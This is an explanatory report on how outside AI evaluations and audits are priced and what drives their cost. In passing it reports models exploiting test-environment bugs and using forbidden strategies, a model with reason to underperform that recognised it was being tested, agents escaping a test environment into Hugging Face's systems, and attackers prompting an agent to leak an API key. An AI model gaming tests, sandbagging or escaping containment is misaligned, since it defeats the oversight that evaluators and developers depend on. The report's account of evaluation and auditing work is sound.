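# What third-party AI evaluations and audits cost, and how they are charged

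## What outside evaluations and audits involve, and how they can be charged

In a third-party AI evaluation, an organization outside the company that builds a model (the developer) tests what the model can do or tends to do. In a third-party AI audit, an outside organization checks the developer's claims, practices or legal compliance against a stated standard, and the audit may include evaluations. Either can take specialists from a few days to several months, and neither side can reliably predict how long a job will take, which makes the work awkward to price.

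Demand for outside evaluations and audits is growing. In September 2026 President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and no uniform rules govern the work. The usual argument for bringing in outsiders predates the pledge. At a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

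In June 2026, the non-profit METR (2026) carried out a typical evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave the model a suite of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes 50% of the time.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their makers, is doing something closer to an audit. It is one of four outside bodies named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect it, using training data and records of past interventions as well as the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms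 as six people for four months, with four claims to check and two reports to write.

The vocabulary is not quite settled. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for the broader judgment, which may also rest on documents and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and claims to give others assurance about them. The definition deliberately leaves open how much effort this takes, and the paper proposes four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, rely heavily on what the company provides. Those at the highest level take so little on trust that they could rule out deliberate deception.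 The two upper levels are not yet feasible, and cost rises with each level, so a price estimate for an audit means little unless it specifies the level it assumes.

Non-profits such as METR and Transluce do much of this work, as do companies such as Irregular and Goodfire. Governments have set up their own institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate such work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026.

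### What the money pays for

The first cost is the time of the evaluator's specialists, who choose the tests, write or adapt the code, run it, read transcripts of what the model did and write the report. If Apollo's six people work full time on OpenAI for four months, that is 24 person-months.

Model use and computing are additional costs. Developers normally charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text, and a model uses a great many tokens on a long task. One group spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Evaluators can reduce these costs by using fewer test questions or fewer repeats, but this makes the result less certain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to weigh cost against certainty when they design the test.

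A score also needs a baseline for comparison, which often comes from testing people. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), Britain's AI Security Institute says it compares models with human experts or non-experts, depending on the risk, or with other leading models. It also employs specialists to probe models by hand, and sometimes runs studies of whether people do a task better with the model than with, say, an internet search. These studies are slow and need careful design, so the institute cannot run them for every subject.

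Evaluations also require security, because an evaluator may hold an unreleased model and notes on how to get dangerous answers out of it. The British institute hires people to attack its own systems, splits its staff into groups that see only what they need, and gives each developer and each test a code name. OpenAI's scheme with Apollo and the others provides for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

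The developer's staff time is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on the evaluator's invoice. The AI Security Institute wants regular technical discussions with the people who know the model best, before and during testing. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* also lists computing, development effort and disruption to infrastructure or release plans among the burdens on the developer.

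According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as money or as credits for using its models, though some decline it, and no payment ever depends on the results. This rule leaves open how payment should vary with the length of the work, which is harder to agree on.

### Why the effort is hard to predict

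Outside evaluators tend to get access late. Until recently they often worked on the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest continuous access in OpenAI's entry is between two and three weeks. The British institute estimated in 2024 that automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, and that a thorough examination with expert probing and human studies can take several weeks. An evaluator with a short window may therefore have to stop before it has answered its questions.

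The model may also change during testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects passages about this from system cards, the documents that developers publish when they release a model. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. The model was released on 5 February. Apollo expected that the experiments it wanted would take a significant amount of time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. With each new checkpoint, the evaluator must decide which tests to rerun. Changes can also make a finished audit out of date. Brundage and colleagues expect that changes to a model and the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want new reviews after major changes,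 but the number of reviews can't be known in advance.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through better prompts, tools or further training. The evaluator tries a prompt, looks at the result, changes something and tries again, with no natural end point. More computing also helps. When the British institute raised the budget for one set of simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and OpenAI points out that it was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI advises calling the score a lower bound in such cases, but that doesn't tell the evaluator when to stop. Researchers including European Commission staff have proposed a proportionality test, summarised in the Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). Evaluators would weigh what an evaluation reveals about a risk against its burden, and choose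 a lighter method where one is about as informative. This should help in choosing between known methods, but it helps less in deciding whether to continue elicitation, because the evaluator can't tell whether another week would turn something up without doing the work.

Evaluations commonly produce odd results that take extra work to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in METR's test environment, or used forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, which is its usual rule, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4, human review of the suspicious successes cut METR's estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. People have to find and read such attempts and decide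 how to treat them, and nobody knows before the run how many there will be. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognising that it is being tested, causes similar trouble. When Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the answers looked fine, but Apollo also read the model's intermediate reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples. The British institute's practice is to follow a worrying finding in quick tests with more intensive ones, so such a finding makes the job longer.

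Preparation can reduce some of the uncertainty. The institute designs and reviews its experiments, and even drafts the form of the report, before it receives the model. It cannot settle the final prompts and settings until it sees how the model behaves. An evaluator can therefore estimate the cost of preparation fairly well but the cost of elicitation rather badly, and a contract with a single price for both combines two quite different risks.

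### The forms of charge

Any charge is based on a scope, which is the set of questions the parties agree at the start that the evaluation or audit must answer. If the developer later adds a question, that is new work and calls for a new price. If an existing question turns out harder than expected, the cost or time beyond the estimate is an overrun. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as issues emerge. That makes sense for an audit, but it blurs the line between new work and overruns and makes any price agreed at the start less meaningful.

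Under a fixed fee, the parties agree on one price in advance, and the evaluator bears any overrun. Under an hourly or daily rate, the developer pays for the time and materials the evaluator uses, and so bears any overrun. A capped fee is an hourly charge with an agreed maximum. The developer bears any overrun up to the cap. Beyond it, the evaluator either finishes the work at its own expense or stops, and a careful contract specifies which.

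Payment by stages divides the job into stages, each with its own price and result, and the developer decides after each one whether to buy the next. If a stage has a fixed price, the evaluator pays for any overrun within it, and the developer pays for any further stages.

A levy is a charge that all regulated companies share, and it isn't tied to any one company's review. If a review runs over budget, all the contributors cover the extra cost or the fund buys fewer reviews. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a similar arrangement, in which the leading developers would pay into a common fund for assessments and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money.

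Cost recovery means that a public body charges the companies it regulates for the cost of regulating them. The body can collect the money through hourly charges, fixed fees or a levy. If a review costs more than expected, hourly charges pass the extra cost to the company under review, while fixed fees leave the public body to cover it from its budget or raise its fees later.

### An invented example

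As an invented example, suppose an evaluation takes 30 days with probability 0.5, 40 days with probability 0.3, and 90 days with probability 0.2, the last being the case where something unexpected turns up. Each day costs the evaluator $2,000. The expected length is 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 45 days, so the expected cost is $90,000. An evaluator that quoted $60,000, the cost of a job of the most probable length, would lose $30,000 per job on average.

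The table shows what the developer pays under three ways of charging, assuming a daily rate equal to the evaluator's cost and a cap of 60 days. In the last column, the evaluator finishes the long job at its own expense.

| Length of the job | Probability | Cost to the evaluator | Fixed fee | Hourly charge | Capped fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
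| 40 days | 0.3 | $80,000 | $90,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 90 days | 0.2 | $180,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Average | | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $78,000 |

With a fixed fee of $90,000, the evaluator makes a profit of $30,000 on a short job and $10,000 on a medium-length one, but loses $90,000 on a long one. These gains and losses balance out over many jobs, but a small evaluator may not do many. If it does three a year, the chance of at least one long job is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. One long job is enough for a loss that year, since the other two can make a profit of at most $60,000.

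The cap costs the evaluator $60,000 on the long job. That job has a probability of 0.2, so the cap shifts an expected cost of $12,000 from the developer to the evaluator. To break even, the evaluator would have to charge about $2,308 a day, because it works 45 days on average but can bill only 39. If the evaluator instead stops at day 60, the developer has paid $120,000 for an unfinished evaluation, and this happens only on jobs where something odd turned up.

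Charging in stages lets the parties use what they learn along the way. Suppose they agree on 30 days for $60,000 and then reassess. Half of such jobs are finished by then. Of the rest, 60% need 10 more days and 40% need 60 more, so the expected remainder is another 30 days, as long as the first stage. Any job still unfinished at day 40 needs exactly 50 more days, which cost $100,000 at the same daily rate. The developer then knows the price and can decide whether to pay it or leave the question unanswered.

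### How each form rewards haste or delay

With a fixed fee, the evaluator saves $2,000 for every day of work it leaves out. On day 40 of a long job, it would end with a $10,000 profit if it wrote up what it had, and a $90,000 loss if it finished the work. The developer will have difficulty noticing, because a report after thin elicitation looks much like a report after thorough elicitation on a weak model. The developer may not mind either, since a low estimate of a dangerous ability is convenient when a release date is near. It also gains by slipping extra questions into the scope, because it pays nothing more for them.

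Fixed fees also attract the longest jobs. The developer has usually tested the model itself and may know better than the evaluator how much work the evaluation will take. A developer that expects a 30-day job will refuse to pay a fixed $90,000 if another evaluator charges by the day. The remaining jobs average 60 days and cost $120,000, so the fee has to rise to that amount. That is too much for customers with 40-day jobs, and once they leave, only the 90-day jobs are left.

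Hourly charges reverse the evaluator's incentive, because it earns more by continuing. It can always give a plausible reason for more elicitation. In the invented example, the daily rate only covers cost, so this incentive would arise only if the rate included a profit or the staff would otherwise be idle. The developer now has a reason to cut the work short, which it can do by narrowing the questions, handing over the model late or ending access on the release date.

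A capped fee combines the two, charging by the day up to a limit. Under a 60-day cap, an evaluator that could finish in 40 days can bill for 20 more, so it has little reason to hurry. Once it reaches the cap, further work is unpaid, which gives it a strong reason to stop.

When an evaluation is paid for in stages, the evaluator has an incentive to end each stage with a reason for another, and the developer can stop after a stage with unwelcome results. The parties can guard against both by agreeing in writing beforehand which results lead to the next stage, much as the British institute does with its successive levels of testing.

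A levy gives the developer less control over the evaluator, since the fund pays, and that is a large part of its appeal. It also gives the developer less reason to be quick. If ten developers share costs equally and one holds up the evaluator for a day with slow paperwork, at a cost of $2,000, that developer pays only $200 of it. If the fund has a fixed annual budget, its managers will be tempted to cut long jobs short for the sake of others in the queue. A public body that recovers its costs from companies faces the same pressures. If companies reimburse every hour, the body loses little by taking longer. If they pay a fixed fee, its staff must either finish within the budget or let applications wait.

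## What it costs to run an AI model through a set of tests

The daily rates in the invented example above pay for people. Running the model is a separate expense, with a simple formula:

run cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

If a model attempts 200 tasks five times each, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens at $5 per million, the 1,000 attempts cost $10 each, or $10,000 in total. With ten times as many tokens per attempt, the same test costs $100,000. Grading, comparison with people and staff time cost extra.

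The evaluator decides how many tasks and attempts to run. It can cap the tokens, but it can't know in advance how many the model will use under that cap, and the developer sets the price per token.

A single price per token is also a simplification. Developers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, and they give a large discount, called a cache discount, when the model rereads something it has just read. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of AI agents (models that work through many steps using tools), lists the prices its researchers used for a million tokens of GPT-5.5: $5 for fresh reading, $0.50 for rereading and $30 for writing. An agent rereads its own history at almost every step, so the discount greatly reduces the bill. If 80% of the tokens in the example are rereading, 15% fresh reading and 5% writing, the test costs $5,300 with the discount and $12,500 without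 it.

### How many tokens to allow

A tenfold increase in the token budget is realistic. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models at budgets from small to very large. Models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when given 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. On public software-engineering tests, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. But on a set of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

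AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do the task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. At $5 per million tokens, a billion-token attempt costs $5,000, and 1,000 such attempts cost $5 million. The relation is loose, and AISI has checked it only on cyber and software tasks, but an evaluator can use it to roughly estimate token use from task length alone, before the model arrives.

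On the 108 office-style computer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the token cost of gaining one more percentage point rose roughly tenfold as agents approached their best scores. An evaluator that wants to measure a model's full ability therefore has to pay for these last, most expensive points.

### Why half the error takes four times the runs

A test score is an estimate, and its typical error (the standard error) shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, this is about 1.6 percentage points. Halving it to 0.8 points takes 4,000 attempts, which raises the bill from $10,000 to $40,000.

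That assumes the attempts are independent, but five attempts at the same task are not, because some tasks are hard for a model every time. The squared error is the variance between tasks divided by the number of tasks, plus the variance between attempts at the same task divided by the total number of attempts. Suppose these variances are 0.15 and 0.10. With 200 tasks and five attempts each, the error is 2.9 points. Running twenty attempts per task costs four times as much and only reduces the error to 2.8 points. Using 800 tasks with five attempts each reduces it to 1.5 points, but someone has to write the 600 extra tasks.

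Evaluators can save money by stopping once the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. *Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper, covers an evaluation of 200 questions with ten repetitions each, or 2,000 planned runs. Across nine settings, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of those runs without changing the conclusions, leaving 60 to 860 to pay for. The questions came from public tests of mathematics, science and writing, which are much shorter than agent tasks. Savings will probably be smaller when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because the tool then requires more data. It does so because the purpose of a safety test can be to find a single rare success. An evaluator using such a tool can quote a maximum price in advance, but not the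 final one.

### What measured tests have cost

The 21,730 runs mentioned earlier, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each on average, come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025). They covered nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Other researchers added runs later, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 in model fees for putting one agent through eight of these benchmarks. On the public leaderboard of five software benchmarks used in *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass costs a few hundred dollars for a frontier model, and elicitation usually takes more than one pass.

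Long tasks cost far more. In July 2026 *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of lengthy computer tasks, cost about $21 per task for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By October, in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 for each task it solved and $664 for each one it didn't. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks had changed as well as the model, but an evaluator quoting a price in July would have had only the $21 figure to go on.

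In the October figures, between 83% and 99% of each model's total cost went on tasks it never solved. The cost of a test therefore depends on the model's score, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. At GPT-6 Astra's average costs for solved and unsolved tasks, 100 tasks would cost about $21,000 if the model solved 80 of them and about $55,000 if it solved 20.

The newest figures come from a single, very hard test called Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models broke into the network in every completed run. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429.

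AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra twelve times, which cost around $2,000 in total at the median price. Building the network took five months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If two engineers had worked on it full time at $15,000 a month each (an invented figure), their pay would have been $150,000, or about 75 times the cost of the runs. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. When models beat a test this early, the cost of building it is spread over fewer models.

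The cost also depends on the model. The Decoder reports that an attack test of 100 million tokens on another simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An evaluator hired to test a particular model can't switch to a cheaper one, though it can sometimes use a cheaper model for grading.

### Human comparison, reading and checking

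METR's time horizon depends on knowing how long people take to do the same tasks, and measuring this can easily cost more than running the model. If each of the 200 tasks takes a skilled person four hours, three people try each task, and they earn $100 an hour, the human baseline costs $240,000, compared with $10,000 for the model's runs. If each task takes 20 hours, the baseline costs $1.2 million. An evaluator can save most of this money by having an expert estimate the times instead, as AISI did for one of its simulated networks, but then the baseline is only a judgment.

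The evaluator can reuse human results for each new model, so it need not charge the full cost to one customer. But METR (2026) observed in a July research note that, although comparison with people helps in generalising to new tasks, many human benchmarks stop being useful as models get very good. The evaluator then has to commission longer tasks and pay people to do them.

Someone also has to read what the model did, and long runs now produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens, according to *Transect* (2026). If a fifth of the 2 million tokens in the invented example are new text, one attempt leaves about 300,000 words, which would take 20 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,000 attempts would take about 20,000 hours, so in practice evaluators have a model search the records and people read what it flags. Kapoor and Stroebl did this and found agents that had looked up the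 benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others that had misused credit cards when booking flights.

Evaluators need to check tests before relying on them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong answers, in 25.7% of all tasks and 42.2% of those in safety and alignment benchmarks. Some of these were false alarms, as only about 73% of a sample of the agent's findings held up under a strict standard when the researchers reviewed them by hand. Even so, an evaluator that uses 200 existing tasks should expect to repair or discard many of them, and cost estimates based on tokens leave out this skilled work.

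### Recorded spending and repriced cost

Even the cost of a finished test is not always clear. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated tests harder for AI models to tell from real use. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and converses with the model under test. An ordinary Petri audit cost about a dollar. In their most expensive version, the auditor drafted four candidate messages at each turn and revised each one twice using comments from a copy of the model under test.

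An appendix to the September 2026 paper gives two costs for this version. One is the spending recorded in the logs, and the other is what the same token counts would have cost without a fault in the code.

| Model under test | Ordinary audit | Recorded cost, realistic version | Repriced cost, realistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | $0.93 | $38.10 | $19.20 |
| Opus 4.8 | $1.44 | $79.30 | $33.80 |
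| GPT-5.5 | $1.53 | $37.70 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.83 | $29.60 | $23.90 |

The fault was in how the code cached text. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price to reread stored text, but 25% more than the normal price to store it. The code stored each whole request, including the part that changed every time, so the next request could hardly ever reuse it. On Sonnet 4.6, storing text made up 73% of the recorded cost. The calls that compared candidate messages cost 25% more than they would have without caching. The repriced figures are approximate and could be off by about 25% in either direction. The logs for GPT-5.5 and Gemini lacked caching details, so their recorded costs are upper limits.

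An evaluator on an hourly or cost-plus contract would presumably have billed the customer the recorded $79.30 for each Opus audit, including the extra cost caused by the fault. Under a fixed fee, the evaluator would have paid that extra cost. Either way, a later quote based on the old invoices would be more than twice as high as necessary.

Judging was another large cost. The experiments in the paper used about $200,000 of model time at list prices. For the revised-message technique, producing the audits cost about $91,000 and judging their realism about $59,000. For a second technique, which ran the model inside real coding software, producing the audits cost $10,000 and judging them $33,200, mainly because the researchers judged the same audits many times. The run-cost formula alone would have missed most of the second technique's cost. Pilot runs and abandoned versions of the first technique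 cost a further $32,000.

Subscriptions can separate spending from cost even further. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which agents forecast world events, ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on plans costing roughly $220 a month each, and reports that the same work might cost ten times as much at metered prices. One remedy is to log the tokens and price them all from one frozen list, as the toolkit in *AstaBench* (2025) does to keep costs comparable over time. The resulting figures are useful for comparing agents but don't show what evaluators actually paid.

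### Cheaper scores and dearer tests

The price of reaching a given score is falling very fast, which pushes quotes down. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025), Ben Cottier said it was falling between nine-fold and 900-fold a year, and that it was unclear whether that pace would continue. The rate varies widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of passing one mathematics test fell 24.5-fold a year, while the cost of passing another fell only 3.23-fold.

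Meanwhile, it takes more and more computing to find out what the newest models can do. Cottier pointed out in the same talk that models do better the more one spends on running them, so thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year. Cottier thought this was worth the money because an ability that is expensive to demonstrate today will soon be cheap for everyone. AISI's later results support the point that models do better with more spending. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated time horizon of the leading models on its cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

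Whether a quote given six months ahead turns out too high or too low depends on the job. Suppose a customer wants to know whether a model can reach a fixed score, doesn't mind which model is used, and the test costs $10,000 today. If the cost falls nine-fold a year, the bottom of Cottier's range, the test will cost about $3,300 in six months. At the slower of the rates for the two mathematics tests, it will cost about $5,600, and at the faster rate about $2,000. A fixed price of $10,000 would leave the evaluator with a large profit.

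A customer with a new model gets no such discount, because the evaluator has to run that model and give it tasks near the limit of its ability. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, finds that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every three months, and AISI estimates 4.7 months for cyber tasks. If tokens grow with task length as AISI found, and the price per token stays the same, testing that costs $10,000 today would cost between $19,000 and $40,000 in six months. This projection is rough and the trends may not hold, but it suggests that the cost will rise, unlike in the first case.

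Individual models depart from both trends. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy for 61% less than GPT-6 Astra, so a quote based on the older model would have been two and a half times the actual cost. An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by quoting the number of attempts and the token budget and charging for tokens at the price on the day, or by having the developer supply model credits. The developer then bears the risk of a price change, which is reasonable since it sets the price. The evaluator can't pass on the risk of choosing too small a budget, but AISI is working on methods to predict the results of large budgets from cheaper runs, which would help reduce that risk.

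### Whether access can stand in for computing

An evaluator who can see inside a model may be able to learn some of what would otherwise require paying for more runs. Developers resist giving this access, partly to protect trade secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

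Their study, published in November 2026, measures how far access, data and computing can replace each other. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, from the final answer alone to the hidden layers, which are the values the model computes on the way to its answer. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which was their measure of computing. They then scored the probe under every combination and grouped the combinations that did equally well, to show where an auditor could use less of one resource by using more of another.

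One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to audit. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest probes, whereas access to the models' internals reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor needs enough outputs to estimate the two averages.

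More computing power could not make up for limited access when the task was to catch a developer that returns the model's answer to a different question from the one asked. A probe that saw only the final answers did no better than random guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The evidence must come from the model's internals because the substituted answers are designed to look plausible.

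The remaining task was to detect lies by four openly available language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues measured quality as the chance that the probe ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe averaged 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. Thirty times the data nearly made up for the missing layer, and fully did so on one of the four models. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, the average was 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing, which suggests that a developer could often save the auditor a lot of data collection by granting fairly narrow access.

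The study has no figures for what a query, a layer or a day of secure access costs, so a developer can't use these exchange rates to work out whether handing over a hidden layer is cheaper than paying for 2,900 more conversations. The study measures computing by the size of a probe with at most 200,000 parameters. An evaluator testing dangerous abilities usually has to decide whether to let an agent work for another 50 million tokens, which the experiments don't cover. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. The researchers also had the right answers to train on and every level of access, neither of which an auditor in the field would have.

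The lie detector's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in its training data, and more data often made it worse. An auditor that bought 3,000 conversations because of the first result could end up with a detector that is worse at finding the lies the auditor needs to find.

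## Evaluations commissioned before a model's release

A developer that commissions an evaluation before a release usually supplies the model usage, so it bears most of the token costs described above. The evaluator's staff are scarcer than model usage, and the release date limits how long they can work. The job runs from a contract through access, testing and a draft report to publication, and time or money can run out at any stage.

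### What the contract settles

The evaluator first signs a non-disclosure agreement, because it will see a model that the public hasn't seen. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, an evaluator may use its findings for non-commercial research but needs written approval before publishing them. The confidential material includes everything an unreleased model produces and everything the evaluator discovers by using it. A model counts as unreleased if the public doesn't have it on the day the evaluator proposes to publish, so the restriction loosens once the model launches. But the definition also covers snapshots, so results from an early checkpoint stay confidential if OpenAI never released that exact version.

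One excerpt also makes the agreement's terms confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause can't reveal its fee, which helps explain why so few prices for this work are public.

The parties also agree on what kind of work the evaluator will do, which largely determines how predictable the cost is. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an outside evaluator may confirm the developer's own results, test the model by independent methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Evaluators confirming results commonly rerun only those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

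Outside assessors can also review a developer's methods without running the tests themselves. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. It had trained the models further, as an attacker might, to estimate the worst they could do. Few organizations outside the major developers could have repeated the experiment, so outside assessors spent several weeks examining the methods and results, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations. A review needs much less computing, but it can't catch mistakes that only appear when someone runs the test.

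Testing by independent methods is the hardest to price. OpenAI describes it as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to make a claim about the model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it often takes substantial time and resources, especially when the assessor has to develop new techniques. The Forum doesn't set a minimum number of days or suggest rates, though it wants "sustainable funding models" for the field.

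### Access and the testing window

By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are public or ready for release, and it grants deeper access where a test requires it. For GPT-5, it gave them early checkpoints and some of its own test results. Some assessors also received versions with fewer safeguards or could read the model's reasoning. Deeper access comes with strict security requirements, and an evaluator that isn't ready to meet them when the model arrives will spend part of the testing period on security.

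The developer may also make requests about how the tests are run. In May 2026 OpenAI asked evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to use the models that way. OpenAI also recommends that evaluators check samples from every assessment for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks and answers the model could have memorized or looked up. These checks make the results more trustworthy but add days to the work.

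The software around a model, which supplies its tools and keeps track of its work, also affects its results. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when this software condensed the earlier part of long sessions while keeping the details the model needed. An evaluator without that feature would have underestimated the model. Ideally, evaluators would build the best software for each task and model, but OpenAI calls this impractical. When time is short, they have to pick a few setups and say which ones they used.

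The documented access periods are short. The longest continuous access that OpenAI listed for the Future of Life Institute was two to three weeks, and Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. If an evaluator with twelve days needs three to set up, two to read transcripts and two to write the report, it has five left for testing. If the developer then replaces the checkpoint, repeating half the tests would take two and a half days away from reading and writing.

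After testing, the developer reviews the draft report for confidential information and factual errors, and the evaluator's staff answer its comments and negotiate over what to remove. A price based only on testing days doesn't cover this work.

### Who pays for what

OpenAI offers every assessor money or model credits, but some decline, so there is no standard arrangement. METR accepts credits but not money. It describes both practices as its standard policy in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report of the outside investigation into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

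METR's donors therefore pay its staff costs. Donations have partly made up for the lack of a proper funding mechanism, but the Tech Policy Press proposal for a common fund calls them "unpredictable and insufficient".

In effect, the developer covers any overrun in model use and METR covers any overrun in staff time, so METR has little financial reason to save tokens and a strong reason to save its people's time. Because METR refuses a fee, the developer can't reward a favorable report with money. But the developer still decides whether to grant access and credits next time, so METR isn't independent of it.

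Free credits can make waste or theft harder to notice. In a security report from August, METR (2026) describes how attackers found an application that one of its researchers had put online in March 2026. They got an AI agent running there to reveal a key to METR's account with a model developer, and over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. The usage didn't stand out because METR was used to very large token volumes and strange error messages from pre-release tests. METR also wasn't paying for the tokens, so spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time that kind of key couldn't be given a limit. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. Agreeing on a token budget makes sense even when the credits are free, because both sides then have a figure to compare with actual use.

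### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness can leave an evaluator unable to interpret a complete set of results. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the model had a reason to do badly, because it recognized that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly. But Apollo found signs of awareness in about half of these samples and none in the comparison samples, so the model may have behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested.

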